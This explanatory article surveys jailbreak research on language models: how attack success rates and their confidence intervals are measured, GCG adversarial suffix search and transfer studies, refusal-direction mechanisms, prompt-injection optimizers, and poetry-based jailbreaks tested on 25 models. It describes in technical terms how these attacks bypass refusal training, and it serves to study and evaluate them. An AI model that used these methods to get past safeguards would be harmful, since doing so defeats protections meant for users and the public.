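# Adversarial Testing of Language Models and Whether Their Weaknesses Recur Across Designs

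## What an adversarial test measures and what repeating it means

Adversarial testing of a language model is the search for prompts that make the model do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt that succeeds is called a jailbreak. ChatGPT users traded early examples on social media soon after its release. Researchers now measure a model's weakness to jailbreaks by sending it a set of disguised harmful requests and reporting the percentage it answers. That percentage applies only to one model on one occasion. Whether other models share the weakness depends on what the test measured and on what counts as finding the same weakness again.

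### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Most chat models use these weights to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers start with random weights and adjust them, over an enormous body of text, until the predictions are good. This stage is called pretraining, and one complete training from the starting weights is a pretraining run. The result, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls a base model, has general knowledge and skills but no settled habit of refusing requests.

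Models learn to refuse in a second stage, post-training. Developers show the base model sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and adjust the weights toward the sample replies. They then often give the model pairs of replies to the same prompt and shift it toward the preferred one. The model develops a tendency to refuse, but much of the knowledge needed for a harmful answer remains in the weights. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used these two steps in the same order on small research models and put their safety examples into the first step.

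Test results also depend partly on chance. A random seed sets a pretraining run's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different networks. Each test is run on a single checkpoint (one saved set of weights), and the result may not hold for another checkpoint that the same developer trained in the same way.

### The parts of a test

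*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden prompt by sending a modified prompt instead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out what a test of such attacks needs: a set of harmful requests, an attack that alters them, a target model with its settings, a rule for counting several tries, and a judge.

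Researchers mostly take the requests from a few public sets. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced AdvBench in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It contains 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings that the attacker tries to make the model output word for word. HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), has 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text alone and 110 with an image. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) matches 100 harmful behaviors with 100 benign ones on the same topics, which exposes models that refuse any request containing an alarming word. The nonprofit MLCommons runs AILuminate, which Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe. It covers 12 categories of hazard with prompts, some of them hidden, that each test a single reply, and it grades systems from Poor to Excellent.

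These sets overlap. JailbreakBench takes 18% of its behaviors from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so two tests may agree partly because they use the same requests. A set can also contain requests that models don't need to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier large comparison and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that OpenAI's policy clearly prohibited answering one and clearly allowed answering two, and that the other seven were borderline. The models in that comparison had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any attack, but these rates are hard to interpret as a measure of danger.

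The attack may be a template, which puts the same fixed wrapper around any request, or a procedure that makes a new prompt for each request. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, with more than 100 million permitted combinations, for *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test by the research organization FAR.AI. They ran 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 put together by an experienced tester, in stages against a pool of 360 harmful requests. A version of the test with undisguised requests supplies the baseline. MLCommons reports that none of 39 models scored as well on its jailbreak benchmark as on its ordinary safety benchmark.

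Adversarial tests often target more than a model's weights. Companies that host their own models usually add filters that screen prompts and replies, so a refusal may come from a filter and provide no evidence about the weights. Test settings also affect the results. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing only the maximum reply length could change the success rate by up to 30% under the word-matching judges common in earlier work.

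Attackers have different levels of access to a model. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) makes the usual distinction between white-box attacks, which use the model's weights, and black-box attacks, which only send queries and read the replies. An attacker with the weights can calculate which token change would make a compliant reply more probable, and repeat the calculation for hundreds of steps. Without them, the attacker has to write a prompt, send it, and revise it after reading the reply. Some services also reveal the probabilities of output tokens, which Chao and colleagues list as a separate level of access. Developers who keep their weights secret still have to worry about white-box methods, because an attacker can develop prompts on another model. Zou and colleagues ran their search on open models, whose weights anyone can download,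 and then sent the resulting prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and other systems that they could only query.

The tester must also fix who judges the replies and how many tries each request gets, since extra tries can only add successes. Wei and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, and did not score the answers for accuracy. Timm and colleagues were stricter, counting a reply as a success only if it passed three automated ratings, for compliance, relevance and the amount of harmful content. Judges make mistakes, and a stricter judge will report a lower success rate from the same replies.

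### The attack success rate and its margin of error

Once the tester has fixed all this, and allows one reply per request, the attack success rate (ASR) is an average:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)), Pᵢ)

Here P₁ to Pₙ are the requests, and τ is the attack, which turns a request into a new prompt. L is the target model, which replies to that prompt. J is the judge, which gives 1 if the reply fulfills the original request and 0 if it does not. Chouldechova and colleagues note that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because the denominator counts requests, not attempts.

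Suppose a tester sends 200 requests, each in one disguise, and the judge counts 30 successes. The ASR is 30/200, or 15%. Another 200 requests of the same sort would have given a somewhat different count, and a confidence interval expresses how different. The Wilson interval, with p for the observed rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, runs between the two values of

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

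For p = 0.15 and n = 200, this comes to (0.160 ± 0.050)/1.019, or about 11% to 21%. With 3 successes in only 20 requests, the rate would still be 15%, but the interval would run from about 5% to 36%.

The textbook alternative, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same interval for 30 in 200, but it is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. When no attack succeeds, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain to resist every attack. The Wilson interval for 0 in 200 runs up to 1.9%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. The Wilson interval performed well at every size.

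Both formulas assume that the observations are independent. Ten replies to each of 20 prompts carry less information than one reply to each of 200 prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing strategic games, intervals that allowed for shared prompts were wider than the Wilson intervals by a median factor of 4.1. Neither kind of interval accounts for errors from a biased judge or a badly chosen set of requests. Those errors shift the whole estimate, and collecting more data does not reduce them.

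### Four ways to find the same thing again

"The finding held up" can mean four things, depending on which prompt the tester sends and which model receives it.

| | Prompt | Model | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | the same | the same | Was the result a matter of luck? |
| Reproduction | rebuilt from the published method | the same, under the original settings | Does the method work as its authors described? |
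| Transfer | the same, unchanged | another | Does this prompt work elsewhere? |
| Recurrence | new, built on the same idea | another | Does the weakness exist elsewhere? |

Repeating a test can give a different result because chat models normally choose their tokens partly at random. HarmBench removes this randomness by always taking the most likely token, so each prompt gets one fixed reply. Chang and colleagues kept the randomness and collected 20 replies to each prompt, which gives each prompt a success rate instead of a single verdict. The company behind a hosted model may also change it between runs, so Wei and colleagues gathered their data on each model within six days.

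Published adversarial tests can be hard to reproduce. Chao and colleagues complain that many papers do not disclose their prompts, rely on code that is not public, or test commercial systems that keep changing. In response, they set up a public store of prompts, replies and the judge's verdicts. Without such a record, a failed reproduction could mean either that the original claim was wrong or that the second team lacked a detail.

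People most often confuse transfer with recurrence, but an attack class can recur across models even when no individual prompt transfers. Suppose researchers test two models, A and B, on ten harmful requests by rewriting the requests as riddles. They redraft the riddles against A until they have working ones for six of the ten requests. They then send those six riddles to B unchanged, and B refuses them all. When they start afresh on B with the same effort, they find working riddles for five of the ten requests, and A refuses all five of those riddles. No riddle transfers in either direction, but the attack class recurs, with a success rate of 60% on A and 50% on B. Testing only whether A's riddles worked on B would have made the weakness look specific to A.

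Blocking every known riddle would stop old prompts from transferring but do little about new ones. A researcher who tests only transfer would report that A and B have no weaknesses in common. But recurrence is harder to measure than transfer because the result depends on effort. Someone who spends twice as long redrafting prompts against B will probably find more weaknesses in it.

Timm and colleagues expected mechanisms to carry over where exact wordings would not, since companies patch prompts that circulate widely, so they adapted published methods instead of copying them. Their July 2026 results varied widely between models. The random combinations included 63 "universal" jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, where universal means success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field of harm. The expert's combinations raised the counts to 385 and 231. Neither search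 found any for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaknesses evidently do not always recur across models. But the test excluded every method that adjusts its prompts to the target's replies, so it does not show whether the same classes of attack would succeed on the two resistant models with prompts written specifically for them.

### Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

Whether weaknesses are likely to recur across designs depends on what causes them. Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, and most later work starts from them.

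Wei and colleagues call one failure mode "competing objectives". A chat model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For instance, an attacker may ask the model to begin its reply with words that rarely precede a refusal. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. When Wei and colleagues replaced the opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 no longer produced the harmful material.

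The other is mismatched generalization, which arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. For example, a model can learn from pretraining to read Base64, which writes ordinary text as a string of letters and digits, but its safety training probably contains no refusals of Base64 requests. The model can then understand such a request and answer it without the caution it would show in plain English.

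Attacks based on these two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts that Wei and colleagues evaluated on the leading models of early 2023, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests. This is good evidence that the principles are useful for finding attacks, but weaker evidence that they describe what happens inside a model. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called them a prominent hypothesis about failures that remain poorly understood.

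Some later studies have examined models' internal workings. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) disabled individual attention heads, the small units that relate one token to another, and measured the effect on ASR. It found that some heads support safety and others support continuing the text, much as competing objectives would suggest. *HARC* (2026) finds that in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the internal signal for "this is harmful" separates from the signal for "refuse". It suggests that certain jailbreaks may suppress only the refusal signal. If so, a model may register the harm and answer anyway, which does not quite fit the idea that safety training simply failed to reach that kind of prompt.

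Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) claim in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* that their results support mismatched generalization. On one open model, gpt-oss-20b, the attack success rate (ASR) was 14.3% for a single technique and 71.4% for a combination of techniques. They used 70 prompts, but the two rates are exactly what success in one and in five of the seven harm categories would give. If the results should be counted by category instead, the Wilson intervals overlap, at roughly 3% to 51% and 36% to 92%. The result would also fit competing objectives, since a prompt with more instructions gives the model more to obey.

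Wei and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks are inherent in the way developers currently train models. If they are right, classes of attack should recur widely because developers share the general training procedure, even when differences between two checkpoints keep a particular prompt from transferring. Both explanations concern training objectives and training data, so a new architecture trained the same way should inherit the problem. "Architecture" here means the design of the network and the way it produces text: whether it writes from left to right or fills in masked positions, whether each token passes through all of the weights or only some, and how the network carries earlier text forward. It excludes size, training data and safety training, which can all differ between two models with the same architecture.

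## Optimized suffixes found on one model and tried on others

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that a program could automatically find jailbreaks that worked even on models not used in the search. The program searched for an adversarial suffix, a short string of tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a harmful request. Later tests with more models and different judges have mostly shown weaker and less consistent transfer between models.

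### How GCG finds a suffix

Wei and colleagues had asked models in plain words to begin their replies with an agreeing phrase, whereas Zou and colleagues searched for tokens that make such an opening more likely. For each request, Zou's group wrote a target sentence that agrees and restates the request, such as "Sure, here is ...". The restatement matters because a suffix could otherwise make the model say "sure" by changing the subject.

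The search tries to minimize a quantity called the loss:

L(s) = −log p(y | r, s) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | r, s, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here r is the request, s is the suffix, y is the target sentence with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and p is the probability the model assigns. Suppose the target has four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. The whole sentence then has a probability of 0.0001, and the loss is 9.2. If a better suffix raises each token's probability to 0.9, the sentence has a probability of 0.66 and the loss falls to 0.42. The formula doesn't measure harm. The method relies on the model continuing with a harmful answer after an opening that agrees to the request, so a judge still has to check whether it did.

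Finding a good suffix is hard because tokens are discrete. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to change a single token, and testing them all each step would take far too long. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search method that Zou and colleagues introduced, uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would lower the loss. It draws several hundred of the promising ones at random, computes the true loss for each, keeps the best, and repeats the process from there. After 500 rounds, the suffix usually looks like gibberish.

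GCG built on earlier methods. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) used gradients to find short strings that change what a language model does. AutoPrompt, another predecessor, picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG considers every position at each step. This small change had a large effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, where a single AutoPrompt suffix worked on 35% of 100 new requests and a single GCG suffix worked on 84%.

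To get a suffix that works on many requests and several models, Zou and colleagues added up the losses:

L(s) = Σₘ Σᵢ Lₘ(rᵢ, s)

where m runs over the models and i over the requests. A replacement is then worth keeping if it lowers the total, even if it makes the suffix slightly worse for one request or one model.

### The transfer rates of 2023

For the transfer test, Zou and colleagues optimized two suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna ("7B" means seven billion weights), using 25 requests and a different random seed for each suffix. They made a third suffix on both Vicunas and two sizes of another open model, Guanaco. They then sent all three, unchanged, to commercial models with 388 other requests. A further suffix simply joined the three together. The attack success rates, in percent, were:

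| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| At least one of the four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The baselines are low, so the suffixes clearly had an effect. But the best-known figures come from the bottom row, which gives the attacker up to four tries per request. For PaLM-2, a try also counted as a success if any of eight replies to the prompt was harmful. For GPT-3.5, the best single short suffix succeeded 47.4% of the time, a little over half the rate in the bottom row.

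Vicuna may also have been an unusually good stand-in for GPT-3.5, since its developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. Zou and colleagues suggested this as a possible reason for the higher rates on the GPT models. The choice of source models seems to matter for Claude 1 too, where adding Guanaco raised the rate from 2.6% to 37.6%. However, there was only one suffix optimized with Guanaco, so the jump could be due to a lucky seed.

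Further optimization did not always improve transfer. In the run on four models, the success rate on commercial systems rose for roughly the first half of the search and then began to fall, although the loss on the source models did not rise again. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, with later changes to the suffix exploiting details of the source models that other models did not share.

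### Re-tests on thirteen open models

Because companies can patch commercial models without notice, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, concentrated on 13 open models. They rebuilt the three best combinations of source models from the 2023 work and optimized three suffixes on each. Their judge was Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful content, whereas Zou and colleagues had relied on matching strings in the replies. They also subtracted the baseline:

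ΔASR = max(0, ASR with the suffix − ASR without it)

Some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B. Almost none transferred to the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling models, and the average ΔASR was exactly zero for three of these models. Each suffix was tested on only 25 requests, and a suffix that failed on all 25 could still have a true success rate of up to 13%, though the averages combine several suffixes. The test also favored the attack, because Meade and colleagues had optimized the suffixes on the same 25 requests.

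To check whether the source models had been too easy to break, Meade and colleagues optimized suffixes on the resistant models themselves, but these did not transfer consistently either. Suffixes made on Llama-2-7B-Chat did not reliably work on Llama-2-13B-Chat, a larger model from the same family, nor did the 13B suffixes reliably work on the 7B model. Many barely worked even on the model they were optimized on. The three suffixes made for the 13B model had an average ΔASR of 4% on it.

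The resistant models' developers had all used preference optimization (training on pairs of replies) for safety, while the other models had mostly learned to refuse from sample conversations alone. In an experiment that comes close to isolating this difference, Meade and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the Llama 2 7B base model on different sets of sample replies, one of which came from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Without a suffix, the copy that imitated the chat model gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, nearly matching the chat model's 0%. Yet GCG broke all three copies within the first few steps of the search, while the chat model resisted for much longer.

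All four models have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, so the difference must come from post-training. Preference optimization may not be the cause, because Meta's chat model may also have had far more safety training of every kind.

These results contradict only part of the 2023 finding. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They say that transferable suffixes may exist for the resistant models, but they dispute that GCG finds them reliably. The journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), drops "not universal" from the title and describes the suffixes as "not consistently transferable".

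*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* argues nearly the opposite, that GCG suffixes are "inherently universal and transferable" even when the search used one model and one request. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because an attacker who makes hundreds of suffixes needs only one that transfers well, whereas Meade and colleagues tested how well a typical suffix transfers. They also kept only the suffix with the lowest loss from each run, which the overfitting result suggests is not always the one that transfers best.

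### Two newer optimizers

If GCG overfits to its source model, another search method might do better. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*. They studied prompt injection, an attack related to jailbreaking in which the attacker tries to override the instructions an application's developer gave the model. The forbidden output may be harmless in itself, such as a wrong answer about a fictional country.

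Their method starts from prompts that people wrote for an online game. It changes one token at a time and tends to keep changes that move the source model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading, toward a pattern typical of successful attacks. Both this method and the GCG version used Qwen2.5-7B as the source model. The success rates, in percent, were:

| | Qwen2.5 (source) | Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
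|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 58.69 | 20.66 | 6.66 | 5.55 | 0.66 |
| Human-written starting prompts | 58.00 | 60.60 | 44.40 | 37.00 | 23.20 |
| The same prompts after optimization | 71.60 | 64.80 | 44.00 | 44.40 | 23.20 |

Li and colleagues emphasize the contrast between GCG, whose success rate fell from 58.6% to 5.55%, and their own method, which fell only from 71.6% to 44.4%. (Their text attributes the two lower figures to Llama 3.1, but their results table puts them under Llama 3.) Most of this difference comes from the human-written starting prompts (middle row), which already worked on 37% of attempts on Llama 3 before any optimization. The activation-guided search added about seven points on Llama 3, four on Qwen2, and nothing on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o-mini, so it was mainly the human wording that transferred.

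The other method keeps the gibberish suffix but changes the search. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, use exponentiated gradient descent. Each position in the suffix holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the search updates all positions together:

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ · exp(−η∇F(xₙ)) / zₙ

Here x is the list of probabilities at one position, ∇F is the gradient of the loss, η is the step size, and z rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Each step lowers the probability of tokens that would raise the loss. The final suffix uses the most probable token at each position.

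Biswas and colleagues made suffixes on Llama 2 and on Vicuna and tried them on other models, with 200 requests from four public sets. These are the rates in percent, next to those for suffixes made directly on each target:

| Target | From Llama 2 | From Vicuna | Made on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | – | 16.5 | 20.5 |
| Vicuna | 23.0 | – | 31.5 |
| Falcon | 20.5 | 24.5 | 50.5 |
| MPT | 26.5 | 29.0 | 45.5 |
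| Mistral | 47.0 | 49.0 | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 21.0 | 20.0 | – |

These rates are much higher than those Meade and colleagues found, even on Llama 2, but they may not show better transfer. Changing the source model moved the rate by at most four points, while changing the target moved it from about 20% to nearly 50%. The target could matter this much because some models are more vulnerable to the suffixes, or because some answer many of these requests without any suffix. Biswas and colleagues give no rates for plain requests, so their results don't show how much the suffixes contributed.

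The missing baseline could be large. *VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) lists results on HarmBench, one of the four request sets, in which GPT-3.5 answered 33.0% of the plain requests and 42.5% of those with transferred GCG suffixes. Gemini Pro answered 18.0% with or without the suffixes. One cannot simply subtract these figures from those of Biswas and colleagues, who used a different judge and selection of requests. They do report limited success on GPT-4o-mini and several Claude models, without giving rates.

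### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ask why only some suffixes transfer. They distinguish intra-model transfer, where a suffix made for one request works on a different request to the same model, from inter-model transfer, where it works on a different model with either the original request or a new one. Most of their data concern intra-model transfer.

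For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers used GCG to make 100 suffixes on each of four models: Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3.2-1B. For the intra-model analysis, they paired every suffix with the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs per model. A language model judged the replies, and a human who checked 2,000 of its verdicts agreed with 98.65% of them.

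Their explanation rests on the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. A model's activations at a given layer form a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with many dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts tend to land in different regions of that space. The refusal direction is the arrow from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ a(harmful promptᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ a(harmless promptⱼ)

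where a(·) stands for the activations at the last token of the prompt. The arrow has a causal role: adding it to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse fewer harmful ones.

Ball and colleagues used the direction to define three quantities. Refusal connectivity is how far a request's activations point along v before the attacker adds anything. Suffix push is how much the suffix reduces this:

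push = ⟨a(r), v⟩ − ⟨a(r + s), v⟩

If a request scores 8 along the refusal direction without the suffix and 3 with it, the push is 5. The orthogonal shift is the size of the change in every other direction. The researchers also measured how similar the original request and the new one were in meaning.

Suffix push was the most consistent predictor. In a logistic regression that included all three quantities, its coefficients per standard deviation were 3.05 for Qwen, 3.45 for Vicuna, 3.61 for Llama 2 and 1.06 for Llama 3.2. According to the fitted equation, an average suffix on an average request succeeds about 3% of the time on Qwen, and one with a push one standard deviation above average succeeds about 39% of the time. On Llama 3.2, the same increase in push raises the chance from about 0.1% to 0.4%.

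Requests with high refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak on three of the models, and for Vicuna this mattered more than the push. The orthogonal shift increased success on two models and reduced it on the other two. Together, the measured quantities accounted for 69% of the variation in success on Qwen but only 19% on Llama 3.2. Similarity of meaning, tested separately, never accounted for more than 5%, so a suffix made for one request is not much more likely to work on another just because the requests are similar.

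The evidence on transfer between models is more limited. Ball and colleagues tested a single pair, with 9,900 observations in each direction. Push again predicted success when suffixes were transferred from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, with a coefficient of 1.34. There were too few successes from Qwen to Llama 3.2 for any result to reach statistical significance. They did not test whether overall similarity between two models predicts transfer, and could not have shown this with only one pair.

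Lochab and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with fluent prompts written by a small attacker model. Prompts made for Llama-2-7B worked on GPT-3.5 in 53.5% of cases, but prompts made for GPT-3.5 worked on Llama-2-7B in only 2.3%. Prompts that get past a stricter model may be stronger. The difference could also come from which requests were counted. The rates appear to include only prompts that succeeded on their source model, and the few requests that Llama 2 answered may have been the mildest, which other models would answer anyway.

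Suffix push also has limited practical use as a predictor. Measuring it within a model requires running the suffix through that model, and anyone who can do that can also read the reply. Push is more useful for explaining how suffixes work than for forecasting which will transfer. To test the mechanism, Ball and colleagues changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 so that it also rewarded push. The success rate rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings and fell below the original rate at the strongest settings. This supports a modest causal role for push.

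### New suffixes for each model

All of this concerns suffixes that researchers carried from one request or model to another. Testing for recurrence means running the search afresh on each model. The HarmBench results that Lochab and colleagues list allow that comparison for six open models:

| Model | Plain request (%) | GCG suffix made for this model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.8 | 32.5 |
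| Llama 2 13B | 2.8 | 30.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 24.3 | 65.5 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 18.8 | 61.5 |
| Orca 2 7B | 39.0 | 46.0 |
| R2D2 | 14.2 | 5.5 |

GCG raised the rate by roughly 27 to 43 points on four of the six models, including both sizes of Llama 2, where Meade and colleagues had seen almost no transfer. These models are therefore vulnerable to the same class of attack, even though a suffix optimized on one rarely works on another. The gain on Orca 2 was small because the model already answered so many of the requests without a suffix.

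R2D2 is the exception. Its developers trained it specifically against GCG, and it was less likely to comply with requests that included the suffixes than with plain requests. That protection did not extend to other classes of attack. The fluent prompts of Lochab and colleagues succeeded on 63.5% of the same requests. All six models generate text from left to right, so the table provides no evidence about diffusion language models.

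Recurrence rates depend heavily on the test. Three groups ran GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat with a separate suffix for each request. Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 56%, HarmBench reported 32.5%, and Biswas and colleagues reported 13.5%. The groups used different requests and judges, and Biswas and colleagues required two automated judges to agree. A gap this large between two models would look like a difference in the models, even if it came from the tests.

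The strength of the optimizer also matters, and AI agents are now improving optimizers. In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed search algorithms on small open models, and these algorithms then produced successful new attack strings on a much larger model that the agents had not used. A model that resisted the 2023 version of GCG has therefore passed a weaker test than researchers can run today.

Outsiders lack the weights needed to optimize suffixes on closed models, so they can only try suffixes found elsewhere, as Zou and colleagues did with Claude 2 and Biswas and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini. The low success rates show that those particular suffixes did not transfer, but they are weak evidence that a search with full access would fail. Nearly all suffixes from other models also failed on Llama 2, yet suffixes optimized on Llama 2 itself worked for about a third of requests.

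## Harmful requests rewritten as poetry and tested on 25 models

Finding an adversarial suffix requires a program and a model's weights, but anyone can write a poem. Co-author Federico Pierucci explained in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that researchers at Icaro Lab, part of the Italian AI company DEXAI, knew that computed suffixes confuse models and wondered whether verse would do the same. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025) reported that it did, on models from nine companies. The data support a narrower claim than the "universal" in the title, since verse had little effect on several models. Later experiments suggest that hiding the harmful words matters at least as much as the poetic form.

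### How the team made and tested the poems

The team wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, without help from a poet. Each poem sets a scene in metaphors and ends with an explicit instruction. The underlying requests concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, and AI systems escaping human control. The only example in the paper is a harmless stand-in about a baker that asks how to make a layer cake.

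To test whether the effect depended on these 20 poems, the team also had DeepSeek-R1 turn each of 1,200 requests from the MLCommons benchmark AILuminate into verse. The model received the same instruction every time, with five of the handmade poems as examples of style, and made one attempt per request. The team discarded the fewer than 1% of results that fell into a different category of harm from the original request.

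The researchers sent both versions of each benchmark request once to each of 25 models, using the companies' default safety settings, and collected about 60,000 replies. Three open-weight models judged every reply by majority vote. All three were among the 25 models tested, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. As a check, five people labeled 600 replies, about 1% of the total, although the paper's introduction gives the share as 5%.

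### Success rates by company and model

The handmade poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. For the benchmark requests, the ASR rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse. By company, the rates in percent were:

| Company | Benchmark requests in prose | Same requests in verse | Verse ÷ prose | Handmade poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 | 7.3 | 92 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 | 3.2 | 87 |
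| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 | 7.4 | 88 |
| Qwen | 6.3 | 62.2 | 9.8 | 80 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 | 8.6 | 75 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 | 5.6 | 70 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 | 2.9 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 | 4.9 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 | 30 |
| All 25 models | 8.1 | 43.1 | 5.3 | 62 |

Bisconti and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how much verse raises the attack success rate over prose. They report rates up to 18 times higher in the abstract and up to three times higher in the introduction, and in the conclusion they write that refusals fell by an order of magnitude. In their tables, the average rate rose by a factor of 5.3. Only Qwen3-Max comes near 18, rising from 2.9% to 55.4%, and the next-largest factor is about 11. The rate more than tripled for seven of the nine companies, and the share of safe replies fell from 92% to 57%, far less than a tenfold drop.

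Ratios summarize these results poorly because they depend heavily on the baseline. The attack success rate of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rose elevenfold but reached only 8.9%, while that of Mistral's Magistral Medium rose 3.4-fold to 77.2%, the highest of all. Verse raised the average rate in all 12 categories of harm, with increases ranging from 25 percentage points for sexual content to 45 for privacy.

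Bisconti and colleagues do not report how often the models answered the same 20 requests in prose, so the 62% figure for the handmade poems cannot show how much the verse contributed.

They also argue that smaller models resist poems better than larger models from the same company, perhaps because small models cannot understand the metaphors. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern: GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 gave harmful answers to none, one and two of the 20 handmade poems, and to 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1% of the benchmark verse. But the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models had the higher rate of harmful answers on both sets, and the three Gemini 2.5 models were within two percentage points of each other on the benchmark verse. The company that trained a model predicted its rate much better than the model's size did.

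### Whether the attack is universal

*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on folktales, defines a universal attack as one that has "non-trivial" success on every model family without adaptation to each model. Poetry barely meets that standard. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered fewer benchmark requests in verse (0.6%) than in prose (2.3%), a difference too large to attribute to chance with 1,200 requests. GPT-5-nano's increase from 0.8% in prose to 1.5% in verse could easily be chance. Verse's average success rate across all fields of harm passed Timm and colleagues' 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak on two of the 25 models.

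The team sent the same poems to every model and never revised one after a refusal, so the low rates on the GPT-5 and Claude models are evidence only about how well those poems transfer. All 25 models generate text from left to right, and the "architectures" the paper lists are mostly safety training methods.

Running each prompt once is enough to estimate an average over 1,200 requests, but it gives little information about any single poem. If a model complies with a poem one time in four, a single run will miss this three times out of four. The handmade set is also small, so by the Wilson formula, GPT-5-nano's score of 0 in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of up to 16%.

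No outsider can repeat the test exactly, because the team withheld the poems. The researchers told WIRED that the verse was too dangerous to share and that writing it was "probably easier than one might think" (report reproduced in the AI Incident Database). Euronews (2025) also gives ease of replication as the reason. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* that the researchers should release their data. The lab decides case by case whether to give qualified researchers access to the folktales.

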